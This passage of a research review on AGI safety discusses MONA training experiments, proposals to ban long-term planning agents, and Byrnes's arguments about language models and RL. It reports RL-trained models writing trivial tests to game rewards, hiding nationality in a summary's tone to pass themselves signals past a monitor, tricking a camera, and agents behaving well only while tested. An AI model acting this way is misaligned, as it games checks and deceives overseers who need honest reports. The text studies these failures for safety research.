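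Farquhar and colleagues ran two other experiments on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model turned a description of a programming problem into test cases, then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded these tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code, judged by high-quality tests it had never seen. They repeated the comparison ten times.

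In the other test, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from its summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The model trained by ordinary RL learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher favourably and the identical finances of an English one with doubt, then used the difference in tone to decide. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application, which made the model's decisions much worse. The same change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

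This is good evidence that ordinary RL can teach a model to pass itself hidden messages, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before RL began. In a follow-up to the grid-world test, they started MONA training with an agent that already blocked the camera, and it learned to stop doing so.

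The result depends on how the overseer judges each step. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the loan summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made, the hidden messages returned, because summaries that leaked nationality led the copy to better decisions and so won more approval. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance, not on how it turns out. Even asking better forecasters can be risky. In a prediction market on the loan task, traders might spot the hidden nationality and predict a high reward, and the overseer would then encourage the trick without knowing it.

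Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in the grid world with simple classifiers trained on examples. The figures for the other two agents come from data that the original team released, so they are not a fresh replication:

| | Ordinary RL | MONA, ideal overseer | MONA, Heath's best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricked the camera | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
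| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer never cheated, but it rarely did anything useful. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations were run only once. Longer training could produce a competent honest agent or bring the cheating back.

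Even when MONA works perfectly, its agent will almost by definition earn less reward than one trained by ordinary RL, according to Farquhar and colleagues. The agent could still outperform people, because recognizing a good step is often easier than thinking of it. But an overseer would probably not have approved AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still mostly detect and correct cheating in them.

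MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming test, the model could have written code that looked up the expected answers. An agent could also mislead the overseer about its current step, since it still gains from approval of that step. Designers would need steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues are unsure how small that would be for a strongly superhuman agent. An agent may also keep long-term goals it acquired in other ways, because MONA only removes the incentive to learn new multi-step tricks.

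### A ban on building the most capable long-term planners

Pessimism and short-sighted training help only if developers choose to use them. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in the journal *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell (2024) propose that governments prohibit anyone from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They would also require developers to report relevant information so that regulators could detect unlawful projects.

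The article extends the argument about reward tampering to any agent that plans far ahead. If people can withhold something the agent is trying to secure, the agent has a reason to deceive them or remove their control. The usual alternative to a ban is to test each system before its release, but Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. An agent that recognized a test would have a reason to behave well until the test ended. If the agent had a real opportunity to escape, the test would be dangerous. LeCun's plan to make agents safe by trial and error in sandboxes depends on developers avoiding both problems.

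If Turner is right that trained agents usually do not pursue reward, the proposed ban on long-term RL agents might prohibit some harmless systems. However, the article's argument also covers agents with long-term goals other than reward.

A ban would also prohibit much of what developers want AGI for. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen describes RL as the branch of AI designed for achieving long-term goals without merely imitating people. Running a company and developing a drug are tasks of that kind. Supporters of a ban have to argue that people could get enough of the benefit from systems that imitate people, plan over short periods, or advise people who do the long-term planning themselves.

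Regulators would also have to define "long-term". At the discount used in the latest Dreamer, rewards more than about 1,000 steps away count for little. Those 1,000 steps take 50 seconds for an agent that acts 20 times a second, but almost three years for one that acts once a day. A legal limit would therefore have to refer to real-world time rather than a setting in the code.

A law limiting long-term planning agents would still have to define which agents it covers. A MONA agent optimizes one step at a time but can carry out a plan lasting months if its overseer approves each step. A rule about training objectives would permit this agent, but a rule about behaviour might not. A language model that learned to imitate human planners raises the same question, since it may never have been trained to maximize anything in the distant future.

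The other half of the definition, "sufficiently capable", is no easier to apply. Regulators often use training compute as a proxy for danger because they can measure it before anyone runs the system. *Position* (2025), a paper on the regulation of AI agents, argues that this misses agents whose abilities come largely from computation they do while running. It proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Those sequences would be easier to observe than an agent's motives, and developers would still be free to build long-term planners that stop often for human approval. But this approach would restrict an agent only once it was running, and Cohen and colleagues want to prevent the most capable ones from existing.

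Enforcement is also a problem, because a ban in one country could move the work to another. Byrnes, whose plan assumes that efforts to halt AGI will fail, thinks the brain's learning algorithm may need far less computing power than today's largest models. If so, hardware controls would be less effective.

No country appears to have adopted the proposal. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but it does not ban building long-term planners. Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab are openly developing RL agents in Britain and Canada.

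## Whether to do this research while language models lead

Nobody has yet built an AGI by Byrnes's definition, so nobody knows what kind of algorithm it will use. In *My AGI safety research*, his "diplomatic" reason for his work is that different researchers should therefore prepare for different algorithms, and very few are preparing for brain-like ones. His "undiplomatic" reason is that he expects language models to become ever more impressive tools but never a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself. He thinks someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent the brain's learning algorithm, then look in the published literature for a reward function that works, and he wants them to find one.

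### How much money goes to each side

Byrnes cites a tally that puts worldwide spending on AGI safety at about $150 million a year, including the safety teams at AI companies. Almost all of it goes to language models and governance. He estimates that technical alignment research unrelated to language models gets well under 1 percent, or less than $1.5 million a year. The total depends on what counts as safety research. Some people would include everything Anthropic spends, while others think Anthropic is making the danger worse.

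Investors are putting far more into building such systems. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI Labs, which promises agents with guardrails it has not described, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe, according to Kahn. Together, the two rounds come to more than 1,400 times Byrnes's upper limit for annual spending on alignment research outside language models. The companies will presumably spread the money over several years and may spend some of it on safety.

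Two other ventures are harder to compare. The chipmaker AMD is buying World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock (The Indian Express, *Why AMD is buying World Labs*), but World Labs makes models of 3D environments, not agents that learn from reward. Sutton's Oak Lab hopes to create an agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

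A simple model can suggest how much a funder should spend on preparing for RL agents. Let $p$ be the probability that they reach AGI before language models do, and $x$ their share of the safety budget. Suppose each doubling of the money for language models reduces the danger from them by a fixed amount, and each doubling of the money for RL agents helps $k$ times as much. The funder then maximizes

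$$p\,k\,\ln x + (1-p)\,\ln(1-x), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x = \frac{pk}{pk + 1 - p}$$

If $p$ is 10 percent and the two kinds of research are equally productive, the best share is 10 percent, more than ten times Byrnes's estimate of the current share. But if a doubling helps only a tenth as much for RL agents, the best share is about 1.1 percent, which is close to the current one. A funder who doubts that this work can make progress can therefore give it little, even if they accept that the algorithm is uncertain.

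### Language models may get there first

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. If language models keep improving at a similar rate, they may do most work of this kind before anyone builds a competitive AI system that learns mainly from reward.

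Byrnes conceded in December 2025 that language models "haven't plateaued yet". Two months later, he said "plateau" had never been the right word, because chess engines also keep getting better at chess. He now thinks language models will keep improving but will never match people at figuring things out over long periods in areas nobody has explored. Freelance projects do not test this ability well, since each comes with a brief and ends with a finished product.

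In July 2026, he added that he finds it hard to predict from this limit what future language models will or won't do. The limit is therefore a poor guide for funders, because almost any new achievement is compatible with it. He leans towards thinking that language models could not wipe out humanity, but he is not confident, and he wants far more people to work on that risk too.

Language models could also make RL agents arrive sooner by helping to invent them. One commenter on Byrnes's work thinks language models may be able to automate AI research even without the ability Byrnes says they lack, because so much easy progress remains. The commenter expects new learning algorithms to follow. Kahn reports that Ineffable has hired Junhyuk Oh, one of the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms, and infers that Ineffable will try to automate such research. Little time might then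 pass between the first language model that can do AI research and the first RL agent it designs.

The same language models could also do safety research, perhaps much faster than the few people who do it now. In that case, starting early would save little time. But people would have to tell good alignment research from research that is merely convincing, and Byrnes doubts they can.

### Whether a language model can keep learning

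*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, March 2026) gives one technical argument for a limit on language models. Byrnes uses "real" continual learning to mean what happens to AlphaZero over a million games or to a person over 20 years in a new career. The learner's parameters change permanently, and it acquires new concepts and builds further concepts on them. A language model in use normally has fixed parameters, so it can take in new information only through its context window, the text it can read at one time.

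Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the moves of a simple RL agent as the agent learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. Engineers then freeze the transformer's parameters. To imitate how the agent learns, the frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of a million changes to another network's parameters, using only its own temporary activity. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could find the agent's learning algorithm and run it, but he thinks no real transformer could. He accepts that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying an existing field, but he thinks it cannot imitate someone spending years building a new one.

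Byrnes proposes a test in which developers would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not extend the subject. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Byrnes thinks this chain is too long for one pass through the network, and that notes would not help because the model would have to interpret them from scratch each time it produces a word.

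The commenter who expects automated AI research disagreed about notes. If a model works out in its last layers that a matrix is a kind of transformation, it can write that down, and its first layers can use the sentence on the next pass. RL could teach the model to write explanations that suit it and to notice when one has failed. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain such explanations. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test but thought a near-future one might pass. Nobody had run the test when Byrnes proposed it.

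Developers could instead let the model's parameters change. Another commenter pointed to work by Sakana AI in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to the language model. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. He also expects that a model repeatedly trained on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes and get worse. But he says his argument shows only that language models couldn't get continual learning from imitation, not that they can't reach superintelligence. If developers did add continual learning, the model's concepts could change after safety tests, which is also the main problem with planted desires.

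Mathematics has since become harder to reconcile with Byrnes's argument. In March, he cited mathematicians' view that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. By July, they had produced results on two well-known problems, the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture. Byrnes replied that mathematicians with the right background can quickly understand such results using concepts they already have. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had released the model's reasoning on the Jacobian conjecture, which left mathematicians unsure how it found the answer. But if models can do this much with existing concepts, they could do a large share of the world's research without the ability he describes.

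### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes argues that even the latest language models owe most of their abilities to imitation. Imitation corrects the model on every word, whereas RL may give it one score for a long attempt. He estimates that even if RL used half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information. He also notes that models still mostly reason in readable language, whereas he would expect heavy RL to make their reasoning unreadable, because RL generally rewards the answer and not the wording of the reasoning.

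He suggests measuring each contribution in bits, where one bit doubles the chance of success:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2\frac{\text{chance afterwards}}{\text{chance before}}$$

In an example Byrnes made up, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from $10^{-100}$ to 0.1 percent, which is about 322 bits. RL then raises it to 90 percent, which takes only about 10 more bits. This fits a finding that models trained without RL could generally solve the same problems as models trained with it, if they had about a thousand tries. Byrnes warns that such studies are old and used weaker models, and he cites a claim from another study that RL can teach a model to solve problems it would otherwise never solve.

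He doubts that such a result would mean RL had taught the model a new kind of reasoning. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the model has a 10 percent chance of getting each one right. It will succeed once in $10^{20}$ tries, which is effectively never. If RL raises the chance for each step to 95 percent, the model will succeed 36 percent of the time using steps it already knew.

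The example also matters for safety because it shows that a small change can have large effects. One commenter objected that a model's goals take up very little information compared with facts such as which pastry a bakery is known for, so counting bits is a poor way to judge how dangerous RL makes a model. Byrnes called this a "very reasonable stance" but added that models also get something like goals from imitation. A model trained on many stories will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it can use tools it may act on such plans.

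Byrnes thinks imitation gives language models some human decency, which RL dilutes. Microsoft's 2023 chatbot Sydney, which learned purely by imitation, behaved badly but in a recognizably human way, whereas he often sees models trained with RL pursue a goal ruthlessly. He doesn't know how fast the dilution happens, and he thinks developers can reduce it. But if RL already causes obvious problems while contributing so little to a model's abilities, he considers that a bad sign for models that will get more of it.

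Seth Herd gives RL a larger role. He thinks imitation provides a range of possible behaviour and RL selects from that range, so language models' alignment already comes mostly from RL. The reward can be complex, for example when a second model scores answers against a written document such as Anthropic's constitution. Herd expects the successors of today's models to direct their own continuous learning and to resemble brain-like agents in several ways, which he thinks will mostly make them harder to align. If he is right, research on what to reward will be useful even if Byrnes is wrong about which algorithm AGI will use.

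### Which proposals could work on language-model agents now

MONA needs no new architecture, and Farquhar and colleagues have already tested it on a language model. Developers could use parts of the other technical proposals, but usually not the parts that those proposals' strongest safety arguments depend on.

| Proposal | What developers could use now | What needs a different design |
|---|---|---|
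| Social drives | Rewards for honest or considerate behaviour | Rewards for thoughts that do not also reshape beliefs |
| Planted desires | Tools that read and edit internal activity | A critic separate from the world model |
| Guardrails | Checks on each command before it runs | A planner that applies a cost to every predicted state |
| Rewards that adapt to users | Changes to the reward between rounds of training | An agent that keeps learning while in use |
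| Uncertainty about what people want | Questions when a request is unclear | A planner that weighs possible rewards in every decision |
| Pessimism | Deference to a person in unfamiliar situations | A set of explicit world models with probabilities |

Byrnes's plan for social drives needs an agent with detailed concepts of human emotion, and a language model has already learned many of these from text. But rewarding a language model for its thoughts could teach it to hide them, as training against a probe can. A brain-like agent should be less prone to this, but its programmers would still have to find the emotion concepts within it.

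Guardrails transfer less well. A filter can stop an agent from deleting a database because the command is visible, but it can't easily detect whether a polite email is part of a fraud. Developers could use the model to predict what the email will lead to, but the prediction would come from the same network that wrote the email.

One of Byrnes's readers warns that even current models may stop reasoning in readable words, because developers will have less reason to keep an architecture that makes them do so as RL takes up more of the cost of training. Methods for reading a model's internal plans would then matter more, whichever kind of system leads.

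Some projects would be useful in either case. Byrnes recommends building an easy-to-use secure sandbox and a large open-source model of the world that people can read and compare with an AGI's own model. Other safety researchers want both for their own reasons. Byrnes gives each project three stars out of five, compared with five for working out human social instincts. He thinks there is perhaps an even chance that the readable world model would make little or no difference.

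### Testing and publishing ideas for machines that do not exist

Researchers who study language models can test an idea on the kind of system they worry about, but Byrnes cannot, because no brain-like AGI exists. He compares his neuroscience research in 2024 to zipping down a street and his alignment research in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. Neuroscientists can draw on many existing experiments and know that their questions have answers, while the problem of aligning a brain-like AGI may have no solution. These difficulties are the best reason to think that a dollar spent here achieves less than one spent on language-model research.

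Byrnes's answer is to make the ideas more testable. For 2026, he planned to write pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, and to work out which parts researchers could test in advance. Finding that no solution exists would also be useful, because it would strengthen the case for not building such agents.

Publishing the research could also help people build these systems. Byrnes agrees that research on how the brain learns would help them, but thinks research on what the brain finds rewarding mostly would not. Some sociopaths lack normal social instincts but are highly competent, so he expects an AGI could be just as capable without those instincts. Curiosity is an exception, because it is part of the reward function and probably helps an agent learn. He sees a small chance that explaining social instincts would require revealing how the learning algorithm works, in which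 case he would probably withhold that part.

A reader raised a different concern, that someone might put a half-understood version of human drives into an AGI and cause suffering on a vast scale. Byrnes replied that programmers will probably give AGIs motives with some distorted relation to human values whether or not he publishes, so he would rather they understood what they were doing. He expects publishing to reduce this risk overall but accepts that reasonable people disagree.

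A good reward function could lead companies to release agents sooner, even if it taught nobody how to build one, because companies now have reason to hold back an agent they can't trust. Byrnes's two questions are also hard to separate. He writes that readers should discard his whole series on brain-like AGI if his account of how the brain works is wrong. To check that account, researchers would have to study how the cortex and striatum learn, and that knowledge is the most likely to help someone build the agent.
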